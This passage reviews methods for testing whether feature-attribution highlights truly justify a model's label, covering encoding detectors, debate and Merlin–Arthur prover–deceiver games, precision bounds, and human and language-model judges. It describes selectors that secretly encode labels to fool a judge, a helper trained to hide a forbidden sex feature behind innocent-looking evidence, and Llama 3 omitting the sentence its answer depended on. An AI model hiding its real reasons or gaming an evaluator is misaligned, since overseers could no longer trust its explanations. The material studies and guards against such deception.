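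A highlight that doesn't encode can't have a worse log score than guessing from how common each label is, which scores −0.69 for two equally common labels, so a STRIPE-X score below that level is a sign of encoding. The next table shows the results for the images described earlier, in which a colour determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. Higher is better in every column.

| What the selector shows | ROAR | EVAL-X log score | STRIPE-X |
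|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right picture | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The relevant animal without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch that suits the predicted label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding selectors the same top score as the best non-encoding selector. Without the relevant animal, the colour and the other animal don't predict the label, so the retrained model does no better than chance. EVAL-X ranks all three encoding selectors below the best non-encoding selector, but ranks two of them above the non-encoding selector that always shows the same picture. Only STRIPE-X ranks all the selectors correctly.

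The choice of α matters more than this result suggests. Puli and colleagues prove that some α is large enough to score any given encoding selector below any non-encoding one, but weaker encoding needs a larger α. They chose 20 because it separated the selectors they already knew about. For the animal without the colour, the table implies an ENCODE-METER of about 0.023. With α = 10, its STRIPE-X score would be −0.64, above the cutoff, and the test would miss it. But a larger α also magnifies errors in the estimate and can give a non-encoding selector a low score. ENCODE-METER is worth reporting separately, along with its value for a selector that always shows the same features, which should be zero.

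Puli and colleagues also applied the score to Llama 3, a language model. They wrote reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked for the sentiment about the film and for all the words the answer was based on. In more than 70% of cases, the model chose the correct adjective but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. STRIPE-X was −2.78, far below the cutoff. The reviews are artificial, and the omission looks more like an incomplete answer than a hidden code, but a reader of the highlight would not know that the closing sentence mattered.

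### Filling the gaps with random values

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies encoding in selectors trained jointly with a predictor, in a more general setting than the original EVAL-X paper. It focuses on *switch features*, which matter only through the range they fall in. Suppose a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above it. Temperature matters every day, but a selector that replaces unselected features with zero can leave temperature unselected on all warm days, and the predictor will learn that zero means warm. The paper derives a minimum rate at which such a system misidentifies the important features, and the actual rate in its experiments was often close to that minimum.

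Their remedy is to fill each gap with a value drawn at random from the same feature elsewhere in the data. A hidden temperature might then read 12°C or 27°C, which the predictor can't distinguish from a real reading. This keeps the joint training that was dropped in REAL-X, and the predictor no longer has to learn to predict from every possible subset of features.

Complete protection requires replacement values that fit the visible ones, and these are difficult to generate. Ellinson and colleagues instead draw each feature's replacement independently, so a freezing day might be paired with record iced tea sales. A predictor could in principle learn to spot such combinations, but Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. Their guarantee also assumes that each feature is either kept or replaced entirely, whereas Hide&Seek blends the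 real value with the random one so that it can train by gradient descent.

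## Adding an opponent who tries to mislead the judge

In the tests so far, only one party chooses what the judge sees. Hsia and colleagues took advantage of this by picking words that pushed the judge towards a label they had already chosen. Several researchers have added an opponent who can also show the judge any part of the same input. If the opponent still can't get the judge to accept a wrong label, the case for the right label is stronger.

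### Debating over a handful of pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tried this with MNIST's handwritten digits. They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, by having two systems argue in front of a human judge. In this small-scale version, the two players are search programs that see the whole image, and the judge is a network that sees only a few pixels.

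They trained the judge beforehand to name a digit from six random pixels of ink, and it learned nothing from the games. Each game goes as follows:

1. One player has to argue for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. Both announce their digits.
2. They take turns revealing one pixel of ink until the judge has six. They choose the pixels but can't alter them.
3. The judge scores the digits from those six pixels, and the player whose digit has the higher score wins.

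Before each move, a player tests 10,000 possible continuations of the game on the judge itself. Irving and colleagues played nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and counted an image as an honest win only if the honest player won all nine. They also tried a judge trained on four pixels, and a version where the liar doesn't name a digit in advance and wins if the judge's top choice is any wrong digit.

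| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie not fixed | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two columns of percentages, because in both the judge sees one set of pixels and picks from all ten digits. The liar chooses half the pixels in the debate, but the judge still does 12 to 15 points better than with random pixels. However, with four pixels and no fixed lie, the honest player won only 51.0% of games when it moved first, because the liar then had the last move.

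Making the liar commit to a wrong digit in advance adds another 15 to 25 points. A liar who hasn't named a digit can wait to see which pixels the honest player reveals, then steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit still fits. Once the liar has committed to calling a 7 a 1, the honest player only has to distinguish those two digits, and a pixel from the left end of the top bar is strong evidence for the 7.

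The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only ink. The best evidence that a digit isn't an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the honest player wasn't allowed to show one. Highlights in general have this weakness when the reason for a label is that something is missing, as with the Wikipedia comment that contained no attack.

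### An opponent who gets the complement

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses an opponent during training instead. The selector passes the highlight to a cooperating predictor and the rest of the input to an opponent, and both try to predict the label. Training penalises the selector unless the opponent's error exceeds the predictor's by a set margin.

The opponent is meant to stop encoding. If the selector signals the label with a full stop or a comma, nearly all the real evidence stays in the complement, where the opponent can use it. The paper proves that a short highlight is an optimal solution to this training problem if it is sufficient and leaves the complement uninformative enough.

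For example, one beer review compares the beer's look to swamp water. A selector with access to the predicted label but no opponent highlighted ". looks", "no" and "no". With the opponent, it highlighted "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, found a way past this opponent. Their counterexample works with four reviews like these:

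| Review | Label | Highlight | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | positive | good | The film is |
| The film is not good | negative | The, good | film is not |
| The film is bad | negative | bad | The film is |
| The film is not bad | positive | The, bad | film is not |

The selector adds "The" to the highlight whenever the review contains "not". Its partner can learn this and label every review correctly. The opponent can do no better than chance, because each complement occurs once with each label. Yet the highlighted words are uninformative, since "good" appears in one positive and one negative review, as does the pair "The" and "good". Wäldchen and colleagues don't expect this to be common in practice, but it means the error rates of the partner and the opponent can't by themselves guarantee an informative highlight. This code would not work on a judge trained on random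 masks, because that judge would predict 50:50 from "good" alone.

### A helper, a deceiver and a judge who may decline

In Wäldchen and colleagues' own design, the opponent picks highlights too. They named the players after the Merlin–Arthur protocol from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Merlin, the helper, picks part of the input to get the judge to name the right class, while Morgana, the deceiver, picks part of the same input to get the judge to name a wrong one. Arthur, the judge, receives one highlight at a time without knowing who sent it, and may answer "don't know".

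They illustrate the effect with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. Without a deceiver, the helper can show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and the judge learns to associate each with its class. A deceiver can exploit this by showing the sky from a boat picture. The judge then does best to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so the helper can no longer use them. The helper has to show something the deceiver can't find in pictures of the other class, such as the boat.

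Chang and colleagues had proposed a similar game in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-Wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), with a separate set of three players for each class. They showed that the best strategy is to select the most informative features. But as Wäldchen and colleagues point out, the proof assumes that features are independent and that players show them one at a time, and it doesn't quantify what happens when players fall short of the best strategy. Anil and colleagues, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), merged the helper and the deceiver into one network that argues for a randomly chosen class. Their analysis assumes that a perfect strategy exists, which is often untrue when highlights have to be small.

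Wäldchen and colleagues measure the judge's success in two ways:

- *Completeness* is the share of inputs for which the judge names the right class from the helper's highlight. Its shortfall from 100% is the error ε_c.
- *Soundness* is the share of inputs for which the deceiver fails, so that the judge either names the right class or answers "don't know". Its shortfall is ε_s.

For the theorem below, both errors come from whichever class does worse. Anyone with a labelled test set and a deceiver can measure them.

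A tester ultimately wants to know the highlight's *precision*, which is the share of images containing it that belong to the same class as the original. This is the lookup from the section on choosing a judge, applied to true classes. Using highlights as a code can't raise precision, because precision counts every image that contains the highlight, including those for which the helper would have chosen a different one. But large highlights almost never recur, so nobody can measure precision directly for most photographs. Wäldchen and colleagues derive a minimum for it from the two error rates.

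### Fish, fruit and the missing constant

Low error rates are not quite enough. Wäldchen and colleagues show why with 14 pictures in two classes. Class A has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. Class B has six pictures that each show one fruit, and one picture of all six fish. The helper shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and the judge accepts this.

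The strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, so both errors are 1/7. Adding more kinds of fish and fruit can make the errors arbitrarily small. Yet each kind of fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so its precision is 0.5, no better than chance. The fish are spread across class A but all appear in a single picture in class B, so the deceiver has very few chances to use them.

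*Asymmetric feature correlation*, written κ, measures this imbalance. Let F be a set of possible highlights, such as the six fish, and z one of them. Among the pictures that contain at least one member of F, compare how often z appears in each class:

κ(z, F) = P(z appears | other class) / P(z appears | own class)

For a fish, the numerator is 1, because the only class B picture with any fish has all of them. The denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. To get κ for a dataset, one averages this ratio over the pictures in the class that contain a member of F, using the worst highlight in each. One then takes the largest average over both classes and all possible sets F.

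The other constant is the *relative success rate*, α, which compares the deceiver's skill with the helper's. It is calculated only on inputs that contain one of the highlights the helper uses to convince the judge. α is the deceiver's success rate on such inputs from the wrong class divided by the helper's success rate on those from the right class, again for the worse of the two classes. If the helper always succeeds and the deceiver finds a usable highlight half the time, α is 0.5.

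A low α can hide a code completely. In an extreme example from the paper, images in one class have a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number, and the judge checks the sum. Each image in the other class contains one of these sets among many other non-zero pixels. The helper shows all the non-zero pixels. The deceiver has to find a subset that adds up to the right number, which is a famously hard problem for computers. Because the deceiver can't find one, the judge looks sound even though the highlights are uninformative.

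### What the error rates guarantee

With B for the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller, the theorem is:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s / B]

Suppose both errors are 5% and the three constants are all 1. The fraction is 0.05 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.05, so the average precision is at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If κ is 6 instead, as with the fish, the fraction becomes 0.30 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.24 and the minimum falls to 0.71. With two equally common classes, identifying the class takes one bit of information. The highlight provides at least 0.53 bits in the first case and at least 0.13 in the second.

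The formula depends on κ and α only through κ/α, so a deceiver half as good as the helper weakens the guarantee as much as doubling κ would. With 5% errors, the guaranteed precision falls below 0.5, the precision of an empty highlight, once κ/α exceeds about 15.5.

In the fish and fruit example, the formula gives a minimum of 0.36, which is below the true precision of 0.5. Ignoring the correlation by setting κ to 1 would give a minimum of 0.71, which is wrong because it exceeds the true precision.

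The error rates are estimated from a finite test set, so the paper adds √(log(4/η) / 2N) to each, where N is the number of test inputs and η is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 1,000 inputs per class and a 5% risk, this adds 4.7 percentage points. Two measured errors of 5% could then each be as high as 9.7%, and the guarantee falls from 0.90 to about 0.81 even with all the constants at 1.

The theorem holds even if the players are imperfect and training hasn't converged, so a tester can stop training at any point, measure the two errors and apply the formula.

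### Hiding a forbidden feature

To test whether the game prevents manipulation, Wäldchen and colleagues used US census records and trained a system to accept only men. The helper could show the judge one feature per person, and training penalised it for showing "sex". This setup imitates a company that discriminates and wants its explanations to look innocent.

When training did not account for the deceiver, the helper easily hid the sex feature. It showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and the judge learned which feature stood for which sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues required at least 90% soundness, the helper went back to showing "sex" despite the same penalty for doing so. With a penalty about three times as large, it hid the feature again, but the judge's accuracy fell to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

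Ordinary explanation methods did much worse. For each of six methods, including integrated gradients, the researchers trained a network to predict sex while keeping that method's score for the sex feature low. None of the six methods highlighted the feature strongly, even though the networks must have relied on it to reach about 98% accuracy. A network without access to the feature reached 75%.

Wäldchen and colleagues had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the census data because both are closely tied to sex. When they put these features back, the helper avoided "sex" and still got 71% of cases right, mostly by showing "relationship", which has values such as "husband". This is consistent with the theorem because "relationship" is informative about sex. The game forces the system to show informative evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether using that evidence is acceptable.

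### Checking the bound on two digits

Small highlights recur across MNIST images, so Wäldchen and colleagues could measure their precision and compare it with the theorem's minimum. One highlight from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all 2s.

They ran the check on 2s against 4s and on 6s against 9s, with several kinds of helper and deceiver. They assumed κ and α were modest constants, and the calculated minimum was always below the measured precision. The two were close for large highlights, but the minimum dropped steeply for very small ones, partly because the judge tended to give up on one of the digits. The minimum was also too pessimistic when the helper was a trained network and the deceiver was a search run separately on each test image, because this gave the deceiver an advantage.

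This mildly supports the assumption, because a large κ could have pushed the calculated minimum above the true precision, and that never happened. But where the minimum is far below the measured value, κ could have been fairly large without doing so. The test also used only two pairs of digits in clean black-and-white images, which provide little evidence about photographs.

In a separate experiment with five digits, the researchers trained the helper and judge with and without a deceiver. Without one, the judge made few errors even on small highlights that contained little information about the digit, a sign that the helper and judge were using a code. When a deceiver was included, the judge made more errors as the highlights shrank, as it should when it has less evidence.

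### Why debate doesn't give the same bound

Debate also has an honest player and a liar, but its judge sees both players' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this makes a code possible. In a simplified version of their example, a pair of neighbouring numbers belongs to class A if the larger number is even and to class B if it is odd, so (3, 4) is in A and (2, 3) is in B. A single number doesn't reveal the class, because 3, for example, occurs once in each.

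Now suppose the helper always shows the smaller number and the judge always assumes it has received the smaller number. Given a 3, the judge infers the pair (3, 4) and correctly answers A. In a debate, the deceiver can only add the 4, which completes the pair and confirms the answer. The judge is never wrong, even though the helper's highlights contain no information about the class.

In the Merlin–Arthur game, the deceiver can show the 4 by itself. The judge then infers (4, 5) and answers B, so the code fails half the test. Because the highlights are shown separately, the judge's errors can measure how informative each one is.

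The counterexample works only if the judge has learned the code. Irving and colleagues trained their judge in advance and kept it fixed, so it couldn't have developed a code with the honest player. They warned against training the judge together with the players, but for a different reason. Doing so would require knowing the truth during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

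### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem covers two classes and assumes that each input has exactly one correct class. Its greatest weakness is κ, which nobody knows how to measure on realistic data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of possible highlights in one input, but this bound is too large to be useful. If a highlight is a square patch of fixed size in a 784-pixel image, there are up to several hundred possible highlights, and at κ = 784 with 5% errors the guaranteed precision is below zero. If any set of pixels can be a highlight, the bound is far larger.

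Wäldchen (2023) argues in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that a large κ may be hard to exploit even where it exists. A cheating helper needs many uninformative highlights that all occur in just a few images of the other class, so the deceiver can rarely use them. Finding such highlights is at least as hard as finding a small group of points in a network with as many links among them as possible. Computer scientists believe that no fast method solves that problem in general.

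This is somewhat reassuring, but Wäldchen warns that it doesn't rule out deception. Such hardness results concern the worst cases, so a particular dataset may still be easy to exploit. The fish and fruit strategy, for instance, is obvious.

The third limit is the deceiver's strength. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to use such classifiers for decisions like hiring, with auditors using their own deceivers to check soundness. If the company's search program is better than the auditor's, the auditor may miss highlights that would fool the judge and wrongly conclude that the judge is sound. This needn't be a problem for small tables, because the auditor can try every highlight. A record with 14 columns has at most 3,432 highlights of seven columns.

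The guarantee also applies only to the dataset used. If nearly all the pictures with water in a dataset show boats, water is an informative highlight there, and the deceiver has few pictures of water without boats to mislead the judge with. Wäldchen and colleagues consider this useful because if the error rates are low and a highlight still looks absurd, the dataset probably misrepresents the world.

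A judge needs enough knowledge to recognise good evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the same terms for a system in which one language model defends an answer and another accepts or rejects it, but doesn't claim a formal guarantee. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the judge lacked the necessary knowledge and its verdicts were little better than chance.

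### From pixels to concepts

The game has so far worked poorly on pixels in ordinary photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore first converts each image into scores for a long list of concepts. For real photographs, the concepts are words from image captions, and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, scores how well each word fits the image. The helper and the deceiver each pick 32 concepts, and the judge sees only the scores for the chosen concepts.

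| Dataset | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | Ordinary network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% | 65.8% |

Soundness is meaningless without completeness, because a judge that answers "don't know" to everything is perfectly sound. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the pixel version had a soundness of 96%, but it named the right class from the helper's highlight for only 15% of images.

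Concepts raised completeness by 32 to 68 points. The result beat an ordinary network that sees the whole image on two of the three datasets, but was nine points behind on ImageNet. Some of this improvement comes from CLIP rather than the game, since a simple linear classifier on similar concept scores reached 68.6% on ImageNet without any opponent.

Turan and colleagues also extend the theorem to many classes by treating each as a choice between that class and everything else. But κ and α then need a value for every class, and they acknowledge that neither can in general be estimated from data. With CLIP's continuous scores, the same combination of values hardly ever recurs, so precision can't be measured either. They use the theory to motivate the two error rates and don't calculate a guarantee for their results.

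Concepts are easier to read than scattered pixels, but a highlight that contains "mug" doesn't show where the network found the mug, or whether it was responding to the table instead. This is because CLIP computes the score for a word from the whole image. Turan and colleagues note that their method also inherits CLIP's biases and depends on the quality of its concepts.

Adding an opponent didn't correct for misleading patterns in the training data. Turan and colleagues trained on artificial scenes in which an irrelevant detail, such as a grey cube, was linked to one class, then tested on scenes without that link. In the version with three classes, their method was 94.2% accurate and a similar classifier without an opponent was 95.0% accurate. After they added 105 training scenes without the link, their method's accuracy was 97.1% and the other classifier's was 94.8%. The opponent can exploit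 a misleading detail only if the detail also appears in some images from other classes, and the extra scenes may have provided such images.

### Rewarding an opponent for finding omissions

In the Merlin–Arthur game, the deceiver starts with a blank image and builds a separate highlight. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) instead lets the opponent add to the existing highlight. It seeks the smallest highlight for which no further information from the input would change the judge's decision. This is stricter than requiring a small sufficiency gap, because a highlight can give the same label as the full input and still fail if adding only some of the hidden pixels would change the decision. The patch labelled "ladybug" would fail in this way, since 20 more pixels changed its label to "newt".

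They prove that no scoring rule can reliably get such a highlight from a single selector. Sometimes nothing in the input would change the decision, so the right highlight is empty and the rule has to give it the top score. But a selector can then earn that score every time by showing nothing, because whoever makes the decision never learns what was left out.

With two selectors, it becomes possible. One proposes a highlight and the other may add to it. Let S₁ and S₂ be the simplicity of the highlight before and after the addition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposer's score is

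2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if the addition changes the judge's decision

and the challenger's score is the exact opposite. On the scale that Hudson and colleagues use for digits, a highlight of 35 pixels has a simplicity of 0.74 and one of 45 pixels has 0.69. If the proposer shows 35 pixels and the challenger adds nothing, the proposer scores 0.74. If the challenger adds ten pixels to no effect, the proposer gains slightly and scores 0.78. If those ten pixels change the decision, the proposer scores −3.22. The challenger therefore adds pixels only when they matter, and the proposer does best with the smallest highlight that leaves the challenger nothing to add.

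In a variant, the proposer can respond with further additions that restore the original decision. This leads to the smallest highlight that gives the same decision as the full input, which is closer to ordinary sufficiency.

### Making the judge harder to fool

Hudson and colleagues tried a repeated version of the game on MNIST, with one network playing all the roles in turn. The network highlighted an average of 35 of each image's 784 pixels, and the judge identified the digit correctly from those pixels 98.6% of the time.

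The judge was a small network that they trained on masked digits, with three precautions:

- They varied the size of the masks widely. A fifth of the masks had a size drawn evenly from the whole range, and the rest clustered around a median of 120 visible pixels.
- They built three nearly independent networks into one and combined their answers, so that a quirk of one would matter less.
- For each training image, they looked through a small sample of extra pixels for those that most reduced the judge's confidence in the right digit, then trained the judge on the image with those pixels added.

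In half the masks, pixels with ink were 20 times as likely to be visible as blank ones. This gives the judge practice with useful pixels, but it makes the masks depend on the image. The positions of the gaps then contain some information about the hidden ink, so the argument that random masks protect against encoding no longer strictly applies.

In a follow-up on smaller images, the researchers searched for additions that would change the judge's decision. With the precautions in place, they found none for 78% of highlights. That share fell to 59% without the three-part network and to 34% without the training on harmful pixels. When an addition changes the decision, the cause may therefore be a fragile judge rather than a poor highlight.

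### Searching for what the highlight left out

Hudson and colleagues also checked the full-size highlights for omissions. They added up to 32 pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel that moved the judge's probabilities most. They called a highlight stable if these additions shifted the probabilities by less than 0.25 in total and the judge's output also matched its output on the full image.

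Only 40.7% of the highlights passed. In theory, the challenger should have found these additions during training and made the proposer include the missing pixels. In practice, the trained challenger was much weaker than a direct search. The researchers then made the challenge tougher in steps, keeping each change as they added the next:

| Change to training | Average pixels | Stable highlights |
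|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 40.7% |
| Penalise the worst of four challenges instead of the average | 36.3 | 46.3% |
| Use eight challenges | 37.9 | 55.5% |
| Count a shift of 0.1 as a changed decision, not 0.25 | 54.5 | 78.4% |
| Count a shift of 0.03 | 71.5 | 90.6% |

Even when the highlights were more than twice as large, about one in ten were unstable. The search picks the best single pixel at each step and can miss combinations, so the true share of stable highlights may be lower. The check needs only the judge and the original input, so a tester can apply it to highlights from any selector, whether or not training involved a game. In this case it revealed a problem that the 98.6% accuracy did not show.

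Hudson and colleagues used the same idea to choose tests for computer code. Claude Opus 5, a language model, saw two solutions to a programming problem and proposed tests. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which solution was better from the test results alone. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Strongly worded requests for brevity cut this to just under two, but the judge made more mistakes. Prompts that described the two-player scoring rules gave better accuracy with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts. With one of them, the judge was right 86% of the time from 2.5 tests. The researchers ran only the opening move, so no challenger took part, but describing one still improved the selection.

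## People and language models as judges

Hudson and colleagues' coding experiment used a language model with no task-specific training as the judge. A person can also be the judge. Both already know a lot about the world, so they can recognise evidence in a fragment without practising on masked inputs. But they may also know the answer without the highlight, or guess it from the wording of the question.

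### Running the test with a person

A tester can proceed as follows:

1. Choose inputs that the judge has never seen, with some from every class.
2. Show only the highlight. Keep back the rest of the input, the explained model's label and the name of the selector.
3. Ask for the label, and accept "can't tell" as an answer.
4. Ask whether the highlight was sufficient to decide.
5. Reveal the rest of the input and ask for the label again.

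The order of inputs and selectors should be random and different for each judge. Each judge should also see only one highlight per input, because remembering one would help them with another from the same input.

Asking for the label first lets the tester check the answer. The question "Is this enough to show that the review is positive?" reveals the label, so the judge has to imagine what they would have thought without it. Step 5 is the human counterpart of a model judge's confidence on the full input. Without it, the tester couldn't tell whether a wrong answer in step 3 was due to a poor highlight or a difficult case.

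Many studies with people measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether its reasons are sufficient. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of seven artworks they thought relevant to a term such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked heat maps from seven selectors. Randomizing the order of artworks and maps for each participant was good practice. But the participants knew the label and had already seen the whole picture, so their rankings measure plausibility.

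### Ranking highlights and naming labels

Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare the four selectors from their chest X-ray experiment. For each of 50 randomly chosen X-rays, the radiologists saw the four highlights in random order. They considered which highlights gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, then ranked all four, with ties allowed. The table lists their average ranks next to the accuracy of EVAL-X, the judge trained on randomly masked images.

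| Selector | Radiologists' average rank | Trained judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 | 70.3% |
| BASE-X | 2.29 | 51.7% |
| INVASE | 2.85 | 52.3% |
| L2X | 3.57 | 54.0% |

The radiologists and the trained judge agree on the best method. The trained judge could not distinguish the other three from chance, but the radiologists clearly preferred BASE-X to L2X. The radiologists may have found evidence that the trained judge missed, or they may have ranked poor highlights by how sensible they looked. Average ranks can't settle this, because they show which highlights the radiologists preferred, not whether a doctor could make the diagnosis from them.

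In *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026) asked people for the label instead. Their classifier sorts disaster posts containing text and a picture into five classes, such as infrastructure damage and rescue effort. It first highlights words and image patches, then classifies the post from those alone. Twenty people judged the highlights from 20 posts. In the first round, each person saw the highlighted words from ten posts and the highlighted image patches from the other ten.

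The two groups named the right class from the highlighted words in 64% and 60% of cases, and from the highlighted image patches in 66% and 57%. When they saw words and patches together, they were right 70% and 65% of the time and found the task easier. Some of this gain may come from seeing half of each post for the second time. The highlights did contain evidence, since random guessing among five classes would be right about 20% of the time. But nobody in this experiment labelled the complete posts, so the remaining errors could come from poor highlights or from classes that overlap.

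In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compared their highlights with those of RISE, a method that masks an image at random many times to find the areas that affect the output. They took 20 images that both systems had classified correctly and blacked out all but the most highlighted quarter of each. Ten people who saw the new method's highlights labelled the images correctly 74% of the time, compared with 62% for another ten who saw the RISE highlights. All 20 people then saw both sets of highlights with the correct class, but without the methods' names, and chose the new method's as more helpful in 81% of cases.

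The lead was 12 points in accuracy but 62 points in preference. The two can differ this much because people may choose a slightly clearer highlight in almost every direct comparison, even when both highlights lead them to the same label. The accuracy figures are the better evidence of sufficiency, though they come from only 20 images.

### A lawyer reads highlights from ten court cases

Namazov and colleagues ran the most demanding human test of this kind, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Each case had three sets of highlights:

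- One set came from Brinner and Zarrieß's method, which searches for highlights that are sufficient, necessary and compact.
- One came from an ensemble that scores phrases in seven ways, including LIME, attention and random choice. For each case, it keeps the version whose removal changes the classifier's output most.
- One came from a lawyer, Expert A, who read only the facts of the case but knew which right was at issue and that the Court had found a violation.

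A second lawyer, Expert B, read all 30 sets of highlights without the rest of the cases. For each set, Expert B decided whether the highlights together supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. Neither lawyer knew the cases beforehand. Four legal experts had written the instructions and revised them over twelve pilot cases, because they found little published guidance on judging legal highlights.

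Expert B rejected most of the sets from the two automatic methods on both counts. Besides the meaningless fragments quoted in the first section, some highlights stopped just before or after the words that mattered. Expert B found Expert A's highlights far more sufficient, even though Expert A marked less text than Brinner and Zarrieß's method did (3,959 tokens across the ten cases, compared with 5,183). Expert A mostly marked whole paragraphs, which kept the events in order.

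One person gave the final verdicts, but an earlier round suggests that other lawyers would have been as harsh. In that round, several experts voted on individual fragments from five other cases and found that 13 of 159 fragments from Brinner and Zarrieß's method and 8 of 170 from the ensemble supported a violation.

A more serious weakness is that Expert A's paragraphs were both well chosen and easy to read, and the study can't separate the two effects. A comparison with random whole paragraphs of the same total length would have shown how much of Expert B's approval came from readability alone.

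Which method scored better depended on the automatic measure. F1 in the table measures how well the classifier predicts the Court's actual decisions, and it was 0.77 on complete cases.

| Measure | Random | Ensemble | Brinner and Zarrieß's method | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 | larger |
| Corrected comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 | larger |
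| F1 on highlights alone | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | larger |
| F1 with highlights removed | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 | smaller |
| Sets that failed both of Expert B's questions | not tested | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | smaller |

The ensemble narrowly beat Brinner and Zarrieß's method on F1 from highlights alone. It also beat that method under ROAR, which removes the same share of words for every method and retrains the classifier. Plain attention beat both methods on both tests, with an F1 of 0.73 on highlights alone, but its corrected sufficiency was 0.26, about the same as random.

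These results are compatible. Corrected sufficiency measures the classifier's confidence in its own label, while F1 measures only whether that label matches the Court's decision, and a classifier can become much less confident without changing its label. The ensemble's poor sufficiency is also unsurprising, because the ensemble selects phrases by the effect of removing them. None of the measures tests whether a lawyer could follow the highlights.

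### Correcting agreement for chance

Expert judgment is expensive. Even this small study cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B. To compare two judges, they used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a language model each judge 40 sets of highlights (invented numbers). The expert calls 36 insufficient and the model calls 30 insufficient. They agree on 32 sets, or 80%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If the model had assigned its 30 "insufficient" verdicts at random, both would, on average, have said "insufficient" for 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the sets and "sufficient" for 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 70%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1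 − 0.70) = 0.33.

A model that calls everything insufficient would agree with this expert 90% of the time. Its kappa would be zero, because chance agreement would also be 90%.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the usual verbal scale for kappa, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. These bands are conventions, and it is more useful to compare a score with how well people agree with one another on the same task. In *Judge's Verdict*, the average kappa between people was 0.801. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), two experts rated explanations from vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.68 on one quality and 0.46 on another. Automated scores agreed with the experts at about 0.50 on the first quality and 0.42 on the second, so agreement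 was lower on the second but closer to the level between the experts. The court study has no measure of agreement between people for its 30 sets, because only Expert B judged them.

### Three language models read the same highlights

The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B. Namazov and colleagues gave each model the text of the relevant human right and the numbered highlights. They instructed it to use no outside legal knowledge and to return a verdict, a confidence level and a short explanation that cited highlights by number. In some runs, they also provided Expert B's verdicts and comments on the four other cases about the same right, with the comments either in their original form or reworded more formally. The table gives kappa for the question about sufficiency.

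| Judges compared | No examples | Original comments | Reworded comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Expert B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral and Expert B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemma and Expert B | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Llama and Gemma | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Mixtral and Llama | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mixtral and Gemma | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

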